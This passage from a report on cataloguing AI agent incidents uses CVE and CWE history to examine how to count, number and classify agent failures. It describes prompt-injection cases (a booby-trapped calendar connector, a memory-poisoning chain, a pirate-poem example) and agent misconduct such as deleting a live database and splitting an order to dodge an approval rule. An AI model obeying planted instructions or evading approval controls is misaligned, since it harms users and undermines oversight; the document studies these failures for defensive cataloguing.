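A catalogue could instead group reports into one entry when they concern the same behaviour in the same product, and split the entry once somebody shows that a change stops one case but not the other. Like CVE, this rule favours a single entry when in doubt, but it limits that entry to one behaviour in one product.

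### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) made such decisions for hundreds of real cases in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed each proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

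Each record needs a source the team could retrieve and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The team left 52 leads without such a source out of the registry. The quotation shows only that somebody made the claim, and Kumar and colleagues didn't reproduce the failures. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

The counting rule is looser than CVE's. A record may cover one event, a whole campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. Several reports of one event share one record, as do the malicious files in one campaign. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about real harm.

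This makes the registry manageable, but its records differ greatly in scale. One person's lost files and a malicious add-on with thousands of downloads each count as one record. Kumar and colleagues warn that equal numbers of records do not mean equal numbers of victims.

They also record who or what acted. The agent acted in 380 records. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on what it produced, and in two a researcher only drew out a response. The distinction isn't always clear, and they mark 113 records as debatable.

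A separate field records whether a real party suffered a real consequence. A coding agent on the platform Replit that deleted a live database counts as realised harm. An email that could have made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer. How a case came to light turns out to predict the answer almost perfectly:

| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm |
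|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. That share depends mostly on how many flaws researchers publish, so it isn't the chance that an agent failure hurts somebody. If they disclosed another 200 flaws next year and nothing else changed, the share would fall to about 27%, but the number of people harmed would stay the same.

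The share of records involving realised harm is sensitive to which sources are included. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. One independent research site is the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involve realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but we can't establish that from the registry. In the same 336 records, realised harm occurs in 8% of cases with assistants and 54% of cases with fully autonomous agents. But responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely involve realised harm, account for 76 of the 83 assistant records and only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Among safety failures alone, realised harm occurred in all four assistant cases and in 13 of the 16 fully autonomous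 ones.

Estimating a failure rate also requires the number of runs without a failure, which no public source contains. An agent that fails 50 times in a million runs looks worse in a registry than one that fails 10 times in a thousand, although the second agent's failure rate is 200 times as high.

The registry is more useful for showing what can go wrong. The 92 failures without an adversary include destructive commands and agents publishing things without being asked. The agent itself acted in 82 of the 92, but the published breakdown implies that only 38 of those involved generative AI. The other 44 involved physical autonomous machines without generative AI, which a catalogue of agents that work through software would probably leave out. Misbehaviour is still not a hypothetical category, since 34 of the remaining 38 failures involved realised harm.

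Kumar and colleagues then compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection. Its 1,054 test cases combine each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacks, and every case places an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. The cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve kinds of system: 434 to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. None tests a failure that occurs without an adversary.

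InjecAgent is meant to test injection, so that isn't a defect. The three-of-twelve figure also depends on how Kumar and colleagues matched the benchmark's tools to real products. But a company with only an InjecAgent score would not know whether its agent deletes the wrong folder when nobody is attacking it. To find out, testers would have to vary the workload, permissions and system state without planting any instructions.

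The labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. One curator assigned or settled them, and a second person checked all 487 records with the existing labels in view. That can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree, which Truong-Le and colleagues did measure for their attack classes. Kumar and colleagues also mapped the 451 in-scope records to OWASP's ten headings for agents. This took 964 assignments, so adding up the cases under each heading gives more than twice the number of records mapped.

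### What a report would have to contain

Editors can apply a counting rule only if the reports contain the facts it depends on. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes a list of those facts for security incidents, drawing on 23 experts from universities and companies. The list has 17 elements in three groups.

One group covers the agent's path to the incident: its messages, its reasoning, the data it read and changed, and where that data came from. Another covers its abilities, including the tools available to it, the tools it called, whose identity it used and who delegated the task. The last covers the other agents involved and the messages between them.

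Pustozerova and colleagues ask for several of these both as designed and as they were during the incident. For example, an agent's design may require a person to approve each payment, but an administrator may have switched approval off for small ones. Editors who saw only the design would look for a flaw in the approval step and might merge the case with others in which that step actually failed.

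Kumar and colleagues relied on public information. For 390 of their 487 records, they found nothing in the sources about whether a safeguard worked, and they couldn't fill in the field for the agent's access to tools in any record. Pustozerova and colleagues instead list the information an investigator would want, much of which exists only in the operator's private logs. EU law requires operators of some systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly.

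The scheme also has no rule for merging or splitting reports. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to tell whether an incident generalises beyond the system in which it happened. They note that if categories are very fine, a rare combination of them can reveal which company filed the report, but if they are too coarse, different failures look alike. A catalogue could deal with this by letting editors see enough detail to decide whether two reports match and publishing only the result.

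### Three reports, four products

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company makes a connector that lets agents read calendars. The connector is supposed to label invitation text as coming from an outsider, but a bug removes the label, and agents sometimes follow instructions in the text. Four products use the connector: a secretarial agent, a recruitment agent, a sales agent and a travel agent.

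In February a researcher demonstrates the problem on the recruitment agent. In March the maker of the sales agent finds it during testing and reports it separately. In April somebody sends booby-trapped invitations to users of the secretarial agent and obtains meeting notes from 12 firms, which leads to a third report. The travel agent has the same bug, but nobody reports it.

| What counts as one entry | Entries | Share with realised harm |
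|---|---|---|
| A flaw in shared code, as in CVE | 1 | 100% |
| A vulnerability, plus a later attack with its own source, as in the Agent Incident Registry | 2 | 50% |
| A report | 3 | 33% |
| An affected product | 4 | 25% |

The facts are the same in every row, but a newspaper could truthfully report that all the flaws in the catalogue had caused harm or that three quarters of them had not, depending on which row it used.

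The number of CVE entries depends on where the fault lies. If the connector labels the text properly and the four products ignore the label, they don't share the faulty code, so each product known to be vulnerable gets its own number. If there is no secure way to use the connector, CVE assigns only one number. With language models, it may remain unclear for years whether a secure way exists, because labels help but don't guarantee security. When this is unclear, CVE's default is to assign each product a separate number.

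One entry is best for repair, because the connector's maker has one bug to fix and four entries could lead to four investigations of it. But the entry has to list all four products, or the travel agent's users won't learn that they need the update. Duplicate reports are also becoming more common as AI tools find more flaws. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), one speaker described companies that find a flaw themselves, then have outsiders report it to them months later.

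Statistics require a count of events, along with the number of victims and, if the operator will provide it, the number of runs. If the secretarial agent read 200,000 invitations in April and leaked notes after 12 of them, its failure rate was six in 100,000. None of the four totals in the table includes these figures. Another speaker at the CVE forum similarly said that CVE exists to name software vulnerabilities and that growth in the list is a poor measure of risk.

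For accountability, the catalogue needs a separate line for each product and each organisation that runs it. Suppose the sales agent's maker installs the corrected connector in two days and the travel agent's maker takes five months. A single shared entry with one "fixed" date would hide the delay from the travel agent's customers, who have good reason to ask about it. The catalogue should also keep the original reports and their dates, since they show who knew of the problem before April.

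An agent catalogue can meet all these needs if it doesn't rely on a single total. It would have one record for the connector flaw, with a dated status line for each of the four products, and a linked event record for the April attack with its 12 victims. It would attach the three reports to those records as evidence and not count them as entries. Anyone who publishes a total would have to state whether they counted flaws, products or events.

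Editors will still get some cases wrong, and new evidence will make them merge or split records. CVE's rules allow both. When a CNA merges two records, it must mark the redundant number as rejected and explain why, and it should consider which number is more widely used. Kumar and colleagues keep the old number as an alias that leads to the surviving record, which is more helpful to a reader who finds the old number in a two-year-old report.

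## Giving each entry a stable identifier

An entry number cited in a report is useful two years later only if it still leads to the right entry. This is hard to guarantee. The CVE Program has changed the format of its numbers twice, and in October 2026 MITRE retired a CWE number that more than a thousand vulnerability records cite.

### Names first, categories later

In the late 1990s, MITRE wanted to combine the results of the security tools it used on its own network, but the tools came from several companies and each had its own names for the same flaws. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files across a network. One database called it "nfs-guess", a scanning program called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a public advisory covered it, along with other flaws, under the title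 "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". An expert had to read all three to discover that they covered the same flaw.

A flaw in phf, a phone-book program for web servers, had even more names. In 2002 Martin, Christey and Baker, in *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, listed what twelve organisations had called it in 1998. Six of them were:

| Organisation | Its name for the phf flaw |
|---|---|
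| IBM ERS | ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1 |
| Bugtraq | PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family |
| CERT | CA-96.06.cgi_example_code |
| BindView | #107–cgi-phf |
| CERIAS | http_escshellcmd |
| SecurityFocus | #629–phf Remote Command Execution Vulnerability |

Four of the twelve names, including three in the table, don't contain "phf", so a search for the program's name would have missed them.

Several groups were trying to design a shared classification of vulnerabilities but had reached little agreement. Mann and Christey argued that the classification could wait. Chemists had a list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his periodic table, and the list let them compare their work in the meantime. Security companies could do the same with a plain list of flaws.

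Mann and Christey wanted each entry to contain only a unique name and a description good enough to distinguish it from the others. Any other field would give people more to disagree about. MITRE had already tried to record exactly which operating systems each flaw affected, but gave up because it couldn't find the information.

A common list also saves work. Twelve organisations need only twelve tables if each translates its names into the common list. Translating directly between every pair of organisations would take 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 tables.

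A weak point in the argument is that people can put off deciding how to classify flaws, but not how finely to divide them. Mann and Christey thought that existing tools had mostly settled on a similar level of detail, although they also found that one product had 13 checks for NFS flaws, while one database had 20 entries for them and another had 4. An agent catalogue can do without an agreed classification, but it needs a rule for what counts as one entry before it assigns identifiers.

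### The life of a CVE number

A CNA can reserve a CVE number before the public knows about the flaw, give it to whoever reported the flaw, and publish the record when the details come out, so everyone can use the same number from the first day. If the CNA never uses the number, it must mark the number as rejected. It may also reject a published record, for example because the flaw turned out not to exist. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, rejected records stay on the list so that people who come across the number can see that it is invalid.

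Most rejections of CVE records are administrative. *All American CVE Rejects*, an analysis by the security company runZero, counts 603 rejected records among 31,103 for 2023. CNAs had never published 517 of the 603.

A dispute doesn't remove a record. In *CVE Records States and Tags*, a We Speak CVE podcast, board members explain that "disputed" is a tag on a record, not a state like reserved, published or rejected. The tag can be temporary or stay indefinitely, and whoever adds it must explain the dispute. According to a message in the CVE Editorial Board's *CVE Current States* (2017), the aim is to note the disagreement and offer public references that help readers understand the facts. runZero found the tag on only 126 of the 2023 records. An agent catalogue would probably need it more often, because a developer can easily argue that an agent only did what its user asked.

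Until 2005, a new number began with CAN, for "candidate". Board members voted on each candidate, and if they accepted it, the prefix changed to CVE. For example, CAN-1999-0067 would become CVE-1999-0067, the number of the phf flaw. An accepted flaw's identifier therefore changed after people had already started using it.

In July 2005 the security company Secunia cited CVE-2005-2335, a flaw in the mail program fetchmail. A reader couldn't find the entry because the CVE list still had it as CAN-2005-2335. Steven Christey (2005), in *CVE-2005-2335 (fetchmail)*, replied that such mix-ups were one of the main reasons for dropping the separate CAN and CVE names.

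Many candidates never got through the vote. In November 2005 the list had about 3,000 official entries and more than 10,000 candidates, according to the CVE Program. By then the program had dropped the CAN prefix. Its *CVE Renumbering Q&A* dates the change to 19 October 2005, when every CAN became a CVE and the status moved to a separate line of the record. Anyone who typed an old CAN number into the CVE website still reached the right page.

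### What the digits mean, and what happened when they ran out

The rest of the number is deliberately plain. Baker, Christey and colleagues (1999), in *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, thought a more elaborate scheme would add nothing useful and would start arguments with little to do with listing flaws. A CVE number therefore doesn't indicate how serious a flaw is or what kind it is.

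The year is the only meaningful part of a CVE identifier, and it conveys little. In 1999 it was the year a flaw joined the list. Under the CVE Program's current rules, it can be the year the flaw was first disclosed, the year the CNA published the record or the year the CNA reserved the number. Two flaws that became public on the same day can therefore have different years, and a count of identifiers beginning CVE-2025 is not a count of the flaws disclosed in 2025.

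CVE identifiers originally had four digits after the year, which allowed 9,999 numbers a year. In May 2013, with that limit approaching, the board voted on whether to switch to eight fixed digits or a number of any length. Fifteen of the 18 votes were for a number of any length, according to the CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change (Archived)*. The new rule took effect in January 2014, and the first longer numbers appeared a year later. Existing identifiers did not change.

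MITRE's *Technical Guidance for Handling the New CVE ID Syntax (Archived)* (2014) describes several ways that tools built for four digits could fail. The worst was shortening CVE-2014-12345 to CVE-2014-1234, a valid number for a different flaw, which MITRE had seen real products do. A company could then fix the wrong program and believe it was safe. Other tools might sort the numbers wrongly, have room for only 13 characters, or reject a whole batch of data over one number that looked invalid. Even the American government's NVD at first rejected numbers with more than four digits, according to eWeek's *Mitre Warns of Issues With Software Flaw ID System* (2014).

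MITRE never issued CVE-2014-1000 to CVE-2014-1199, to help people catch tools that cut five-digit CVE numbers to four digits. A tool that shortened CVE-2014-11000 to CVE-2014-1100 would find no entry, and somebody might notice. The CVE Program (2014) told its board that the unissued numbers wouldn't appear in downloads, so databases that copied the list wouldn't contain them. This protected only the first 2,000 five-digit numbers of a single year, but a faulty tool would first fail on those numbers.

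The board had also turned down a proposal to end each number with a check digit, calculated from the other digits to reveal typing mistakes. A check digit would have helped when the Fedora software project typed 2355 instead of 2335 in the number for a fetchmail vulnerability. The mistyped number now has its own record. Vulners' copy, *CVE-2005-2355*, contains only a warning not to use the number and a pointer to two others to consult.

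### When the meaning changes

A CVE number refers to a particular flaw, so its meaning rarely changes much, but analysts can gradually start using a CWE number, which refers to a type of mistake, to mean something else.

CWE-613, "Insufficient Session Expiration", entered CWE in 2007. It originally covered websites that let a login session last too long, whether or not the user was active. Analysts also began applying it to sites that failed to end a session when the user logged out, which is a different mistake. Some apparently used it for session fixation as well, in which an attacker gets a victim to log in under a session identifier that the attacker already knows.

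Version 5.0 of CWE deprecated the entry, which means it retired the entry but left it on the list, and divided its content among new ones (CWE, 2026). CWE now directs readers to CWE-1462 and the narrower entries under it. It suggests CWE-1463 for a time limit that is too long and CWE-1464 for a session that the software doesn't end properly.

Version 5.0 deprecated two other weaknesses. One was CWE-391, "Unchecked Error Condition", which had been ambiguous from the start because MITRE had combined three older lists that defined it differently. In one the program never checks for an error, in another it checks but does nothing, and in the third it fails to catch an error that another part of the program raises. CWE suggests five replacements, but its list gives two of them, CWE-754 and CWE-755, the same name, apparently by mistake, so readers can distinguish them only by number.

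The third, CWE-377, "Insecure Temporary File", named the thing affected but not the mistake, which led to wrong mappings. CWE lists no replacement, and MITRE's hierarchy still places at least one current weakness under the retired entry.

MITRE doesn't reuse these numbers. CWE-1, which it deprecated long ago, is still in its comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0. The page for CWE-613 still lists the old name, the reason for the change and dated edits going back to 2008. MITRE sometimes gives notice before deprecating an entry. Its catalogue of defences, D3FEND, has a copy of CWE-391, *Unchecked Error Condition*, whose description includes the words "planned for deprecation" and three suggested replacements.

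Retiring an entry doesn't repair the old mappings, though. GCVE's *Insufficient Session Expiration*, a copy of CWE-613 from before its retirement, shows that 1,078 vulnerability records cite the entry. One of them, from July 2026, concerns MOVEit Transfer, the file-exchange program from the opening section. Its description gives only the affected versions and the phrase "insufficient session expiration vulnerability". That could mean that MOVEit kept sessions open too long or that it failed to end them when users logged out, so no program can move the record to the right new entry. Somebody who knows the flaw, probably at Progress, would have to do it.

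Most of the 1,078 records may never be updated, because CVE's rules let a CNA weigh the effort of updating an old record against the value of the new information. Analysts may also map new flaws to the deprecated entry, although MITRE prohibits this. Radical Notion's *CWE-613*, a page that collects vulnerability data, lists a flaw dated 25 November 2026 under that number, four weeks after MITRE retired it.

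CWE 5.0 also has a new data format, which programs written for the old one may not be able to read. On the same day, MITRE released version 4.21 in the old format. According to CWE's *News & Events* (2026), some of the new information appears in 4.21 only as notes or in a reduced form. Companies can switch when they are ready, but until then two people using the current CWE can see different amounts of detail. CVE couldn't offer a version in its old format in 2014, because a five-digit number doesn't fit in four digits.

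### Numbering rules for agents

An agent catalogue would contain both particular cases and types of behaviour, so it could run into all of these problems. Suppose its editors create an entry for the purchasing agent that split a £900 order to avoid an approval rule:

| What happens | What the editors should do | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| They create the entry | Use the next free number, 10427, with no category or product in it | A number like MISUSE-7 is wrong once they learn that nobody misused the agent |
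| The agent's developer replaces the model | Put the model's name and version in a field of the instance record | The same behaviour gets a new number with each model, and nobody notices that it has come back |
| They widen the definition to cover any way of getting round an approval rule | Publish a dated version 2 and keep version 1 | The number of cases jumps although agents behave as before |
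| They find that entry 10533 covers the same behaviour | Redirect 10533 to 10427 | Readers of older reports reach a dead page or think there are two behaviours |
| They retire 10427 | Keep its page and never reuse the number | An old report about split orders seems to be about something else |

Plain numbers are hard to remember. People will say "order splitting" whatever the entry is called, just as they still say "SQL injection" 18 years after MITRE renamed CWE-89. Each entry should therefore also have a short title, which the editors can improve without breaking any links.

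Including a year in the number would not help and could do harm. CVE needs a rule to explain what its year means, and separate fields for the dates of disclosure, reservation and publication would be simpler. The editors should also announce at the start that numbers have no fixed length, and add a check digit. They could set aside test numbers, as CVE does with those beginning CVE-1900, so that developers can find out whether their tools handle long numbers before real ones appear.

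Dated versions are useful only if they mark changes in meaning. By MITRE's count, CWE 5.0 made major changes to 1,179 entries, but adding a reference is enough to count as a major change. If every such edit produced a new version, an analyst couldn't tell which versions changed an entry's meaning. It would be better to create a new version only when an edit changes which cases belong in the entry. Corrections to spelling, examples and references can go in a change log.

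Each mapping should then include the version, for example "10427, version 1". The July MOVEit record lists CWE-613 without a version, so a reader has to guess from the date which definition the analyst meant.

If each mapping records the entry's version, editors can work out which old mappings are still valid. When they widen a definition, every case that fitted version 1 also fits version 2, so software can update the mappings automatically, but when they narrow it, someone has to check each case again.

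For the same reason, a redirect is safe only when everything in the old entry belongs in the new one. This is true of the redirect from 10533 to 10427, and it was true when CAN numbers became CVE numbers. If the editors split an entry in two, a redirect to either half would misfile some of the cases. The old page should list both successors, and the catalogue should flag the old mappings for review. CWE-613 is in roughly this position now, but nobody has flagged its old mappings.

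Storing the model in a field also helps when the customer of a hosted agent can't tell which version was running, because an editor can enter "unknown" and the date.

### Living with other people's numbers

The Agent Incident Registry, AVID and MITRE ATLAS already list some of the problems a new catalogue would cover, and CVE itself now has European and decentralised alternatives. If each list uses its own numbers without cross-referencing the others, an operator who reads about order splitting in two places may not realise that both entries describe the same behaviour, which is the problem security teams had with phf before CVE.

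Cross-references prevent much of this. The CVE record for phf gave the flaw's names in four other lists. GitHub, a platform for sharing code, has its own identifier for the July MOVEit flaw, GHSA-QPGC-J6GH-M63Q. Its advisory lists CVE-2026-15967 as an alias, so software can recognise that both identifiers refer to the same flaw.

An alias works only when two entries cover exactly the same thing. Mann and Christey proposed two further relations, one for an entry that includes another and one for entries that partly overlap. For example, the public advisory on NFS included the file-guessing flaw along with others.

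Without these distinctions, cross-references can mislead. Suppose one list has an entry for agents that email the wrong person by mistake, and another has one for agents that send files to an attacker. Both belong under "sends private data to someone its user hadn't named". If the catalogue marked each as equivalent to that behaviour, a program would treat them as equivalent to each other, even though they may have no cases in common.

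Matching entries from different databases is slow work. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE copies of their databases, with about 8,400 entries. Software picked out the most likely matches for each entry, typically ten, and an analyst decided which were the same flaw. Nearly two years later, according to Martin and colleagues, MITRE had eliminated 2,500 entries as duplicates or as outside CVE's definition. Another 3,900 lacked information and 1,100 needed further study. The remaining 900 produced 563 new candidates.

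In return for their data, MITRE sent the contributors a table matching their entries to CVE numbers, which saved them much of the work of adding those numbers to their products. It also sent them a list of newly numbered flaws that their own databases lacked. An agent catalogue could make the same offer to AVID or the Agent Incident Registry, which otherwise have little reason to print a new catalogue's numbers beside their own.

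## Arranging entries by level of detail

CWE has both very broad and very specific entries and links them, so a reader can start with a vague idea and work down, or start with a particular bug and find out what it has in common with others. A broad description such as "mishandles its input" fits thousands of programs but is too vague to help anyone fix one. Far fewer programs fit the description "builds a Hibernate query out of a user's text", but a programmer who uses Hibernate, a tool that connects Java programs to databases, would know from it which lines to check.

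### One branch of CWE from top to bottom

CWE has four levels of weakness: pillar, class, base and variant. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a pillar as a mistake that cannot be described more abstractly. The lower levels differ in how many aspects of the mistake, which MITRE calls dimensions, an entry specifies. The five dimensions are the behaviour (what the program does), the resource it acts on, a relevant property of either, the technology and the programming language. A class typically specifies one or two of the first three. A base specifies two or three of the five, and a variant three to five.

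The SQL injection flaw in MOVEit belongs to this branch:

| Level | Entry | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization | The mistake: the program doesn't make data safe before using it |
| Class | CWE-74, Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component | Characters with a special meaning, in data that goes to another component |
| Class | CWE-943, Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Data Query Logic | The resource: a query |
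| Base | CWE-89, Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command | The language: SQL |
| Variant | CWE-564, Use of Hibernate with HQL/SQL Query String Containing External Input | The technology: Hibernate |

The extra detail in the variant, MITRE's *CWE-564*, is useful because it covers misuse of Hibernate, one of the tools MITRE recommends in its advice on CWE-89. Hibernate protects well against SQL injection if programmers use it properly. But it translates its own query language, HQL, into SQL, so anyone who pastes a user's text into an HQL query brings back the risk of injection in a place they may have thought was safe.

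This branch has two classes in a row, so the number of steps in a branch doesn't always match the four levels. Risk Based Prioritization, an online guide for people who rank vulnerabilities, gives CWE's maximum depth as six.

MITRE advises analysts to map vulnerabilities to a base or variant when possible, and they usually do. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports 28,336 mappings to that year's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Of these, 72% went to bases, 13% to classes, 7% to variants and 2% to a single pillar. The other 6% went to an entry that combines several weaknesses.

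The dimension counts are only a rough guide. An entry with two dimensions could be a class or a base, and one with three could be a base or a variant. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* gives slightly different numbers from the glossary. MITRE's editors have also had trouble with the boundaries. For version 4.0, released in 2020, they moved 24 bases down to variant and 18 up to class, and turned 12 classes into bases and 10 into pillars. The definition of a base provides a more useful test, which is whether the entry contains enough detail for a reader to work out how to detect and prevent the mistake.

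### How CWE's editors place an entry

*The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008) describes how Christey's team built the hierarchy for CWE 1.0. One example is CWE-560, which concerns the Unix functions chmod and umask. Both take a number that represents file permissions, but chmod grants those permissions and umask withholds them. A programmer who wants new files to be private might give umask the number 600, which in chmod would let only the owner read and write. In umask, it gives access to everyone except the owner.

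The entry was then named "Often Misused: umask()", and its only parent was a category for misused arguments. The team identified the program's mistake as calling a function with a wrongly specified argument, and treated the badly protected files as a later result. They then set aside the details specific to Unix and C and looked for an existing weakness that matched what remained. They found CWE-687, a function call with an incorrectly specified argument value, and made it the parent.

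This procedure also reveals missing entries. When the closest parent the team could find for a variant was a class, Christey inferred that CWE probably lacked a base in between. CWE-118 covered improper access to anything with numbered positions, but its only child concerned memory, and Christey pointed out that a program could make the same mistake with parts of a file.

### Chains and composites

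Some reports don't fit under one entry because they describe several weaknesses. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for another, as when a miscalculated size leads a program to write past the end of the memory it allocated. This chain is so common that MITRE gave it its own number, CWE-680.

In a composite, several weaknesses must be present at once, and fixing any one of them removes most of the risk. MITRE's example is symlink following, in which an attacker puts a link where a program expects one of its own files, so the program opens or overwrites something else. The attacker needs a predictable file name, loose permissions and a suitable moment to make the switch.

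The solicitor's agent obeyed a web page and could email anyone without asking. These two weaknesses form a composite, because neither caused the other but the leak needed both. If an agent saves a planted sentence in its memory and a week later treats it as a standing order from its user, the weaknesses form a chain, since the false order is there only because of the earlier mistake.

Editors who overlook chains can easily create duplicates. In C, a piece of text ends with a zero byte, and a program that leaves it out may read on into whatever comes next. CWE once had two entries for this mistake, one under incorrect calculation, which can cause it, and the other in a category for special characters, which it affects. The duplication became obvious when the team sorted both entries by the mistake itself. Christey thought that unrecognised chains and composites probably caused many mapping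 errors.

### One set of entries, several views

CWE's early drafts arranged weaknesses in a single tree, which many people built from several older classifications. Its categories grouped weaknesses by language, resource, consequence and other criteria, and people had trouble finding entries. For example, a developer who opened "Web Problems" would find HTTP request smuggling but not cross-site scripting, which now ranks first in MITRE's Top 25.

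MITRE dealt with this by allowing several arrangements of the same entries, which it calls views. Each link between two entries belongs to a particular view, so CWE-89 can have different parents for different readers:

| View | Where CWE-89 appears |
|---|---|
| The complete hierarchy, for research and for maintaining CWE | Under CWE-943, on data queries |
| A simplified list for mapping published vulnerabilities | Directly under CWE-74, on special elements |
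| Software Development | In the group "Data Neutralization Issues" |
| Architectural Concepts | In the group "Validate Inputs" |

CWE-89 has the same number, definition and examples in all of them. In April 2026 there were 55 views, according to MITRE.

The Software Development view is for programmers and teachers. It uses familiar groups and mostly stays at one level of detail, so it leaves out some weaknesses and can place others in more than one group, according to CVE Find's copy of MITRE's notes. Some other views are flat lists. One of them, MITRE's *Weakness Base Elements*, is a filter that selects every base not yet retired, so new bases appear there automatically.

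The choice of view can change the statistics, though. The simplified list has only 130 weaknesses, and until 2024 MITRE counted cases of any unlisted weakness towards a broader one on the list before ranking the Top 25. In the 2025 data, analysts mapped 219 vulnerabilities directly to CWE-269 (managing privileges). Adding the cases from all the entries below it would have raised the total to 633. Of the 414 extra cases, 88 came from CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges), which lists "excessive agency" as another name.

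MITRE stopped converting the mappings in 2025, and CWE-269 fell out of the Top 25. MITRE says the entry would probably have stayed on the list under the old method. A catalogue of agent failures that publishes a top ten should therefore state which view it used, and use the same view for any comparison between years.

### CAPEC's three levels

CAPEC arranges attack patterns in a similar way but with three levels. A meta pattern describes an approach in general terms, usually without naming a technology. A standard pattern describes a specific technique. A detailed pattern applies a technique to a particular technology and gives the full sequence of steps.

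CAPEC's counterpart to the branch above starts with the meta pattern CAPEC-248, Command Injection, in which an attacker makes a program run their command. The standard pattern CAPEC-66, SQL Injection, is below it. One of the detailed patterns under CAPEC-66 is CAPEC-109, Object Relational Mapping Injection, which targets tools like Hibernate. A tester can therefore move from the general attack to the particular tool in two steps.

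### What CWE 5.0 changed

CWE's terms "class" and "category" were easy to confuse, which caused trouble for years. Both appeared above ordinary entries in CWE's trees, but a class is a broadly described weakness, while a category was only a folder, such as "Data Neutralization Issues", for weaknesses with something in common. An analyst who confused them could map a vulnerability to a category, which doesn't identify a weakness. CWE replaced "Category" with "Grouping" in version 5.0.

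The new word is an improvement, but it came 20 years after CWE began, and any program that looks for "Category" in the data must now be updated. A new catalogue can avoid this by choosing words that are hard to confuse and testing them with a few outsiders before release.

The dimensions had long been part of the definitions of the levels, but readers had to work them out from an entry's name until version 5.0 added a field for them. In MITRE's *CWE-77*, the entry for command injection, this field lists "Neutralization" as the behaviour, "Improper" as its property and "Special Elements" as the input. But "Command", which distinguishes the entry from its parent, has the type "Other", and CWE-564 has no list of dimensions yet. Editors can now also record which dimension separates a parent from a child, and have done so for one of CWE-77's five children.

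Another addition is a relation called "Overlaps", for weaknesses that are partly the same. Mann and Christey had proposed much the same relation for vulnerability databases in 1999. It works in both directions, and CWE's maintainers expect to need it only in uncommon cases. Editors can attach an explanatory note to any relation, which seems especially useful when they disagree about where an entry belongs.

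MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection, lists poor handling of training data under "Implementation", the phase in which programmers write code, because the old format had no phase for training a model. Someone who collects training data would probably not think to look there. Version 5.0 solves this smaller problem with new lifecycle phases for AI, which editors can use when describing how a weakness arises, how to detect it and how to prevent it.

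### Is prompt injection a kind of command injection?

CWE-1427 is a child of CWE-77, so MITRE treats prompt injection as a special case of command injection. Readers assume that what they know about a parent entry also applies to its children, so whether this placement is right matters to anyone designing a tree of agent risks.

There is a good case for the placement, because a prompt is a sort of command to a language model. CWE-77 covers products that build a command from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change the command. MITRE's leading example is a chatbot that asks a user for two CWE numbers, puts them into a sentence and sends it to a model, which explains the difference between them. An attacker enters a number followed by a request for a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, and the model writes the poem.

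The repair is also familiar. The program should accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which would make it reject the pirate poem. The October flaw in GitLab fits the same description, since its GCVE record lists the cause as improper neutralisation of special elements in the AI's conversation. MITRE's broader argument, that CWE describes insecure behaviour wherever it comes from, also supports keeping the two together.

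The repair depends on CWE numbers having a fixed form, but a solicitor's agent has to read letters and web pages, which can contain any sentence. MITRE defines a special element as something that separates portions of data in a given language, such as the "<" that begins a tag in a web page. An attacker can sometimes use such markers against a language model, but doesn't need them. The sentence "The client has asked us to send the file to the address below" contains none, and it would be harmless in many letters.

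Unlike an SQL database, a language model has no reliable boundary between commands and data. MITRE largely concedes this in CWE-1427, explaining that the model often can't tell malicious instructions from proper ones. Yet the same entry rates cleaning the user's input as a highly effective remedy. That may be true for a form that accepts two CWE numbers, but it is hard to see how it could be for an agent that reads mail.

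MITRE uses "neutralisation" for any process that ensures input is safe to use, whatever the method. A defender of the placement could argue that this might include training a model to ignore planted instructions. That defence is weak, because such training lowers the risk but doesn't ensure that the input is safe.

Indirect prompt injection, the most common agent case, may not belong in CWE-1427. According to MITRE's mapping notes, the root cause might be a different weakness when a prompt includes third-party text that the product shouldn't have trusted, as can happen in these attacks. A June 2026 flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building programming tools, shows the difficulty of classifying such cases. Files in a downloaded project could change the instructions of Theia's AI agent as soon as somebody opened the project. The flaw's record in GCVE's *CWE-1427* has two weakness types,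 CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers bringing in functionality from an untrusted source.

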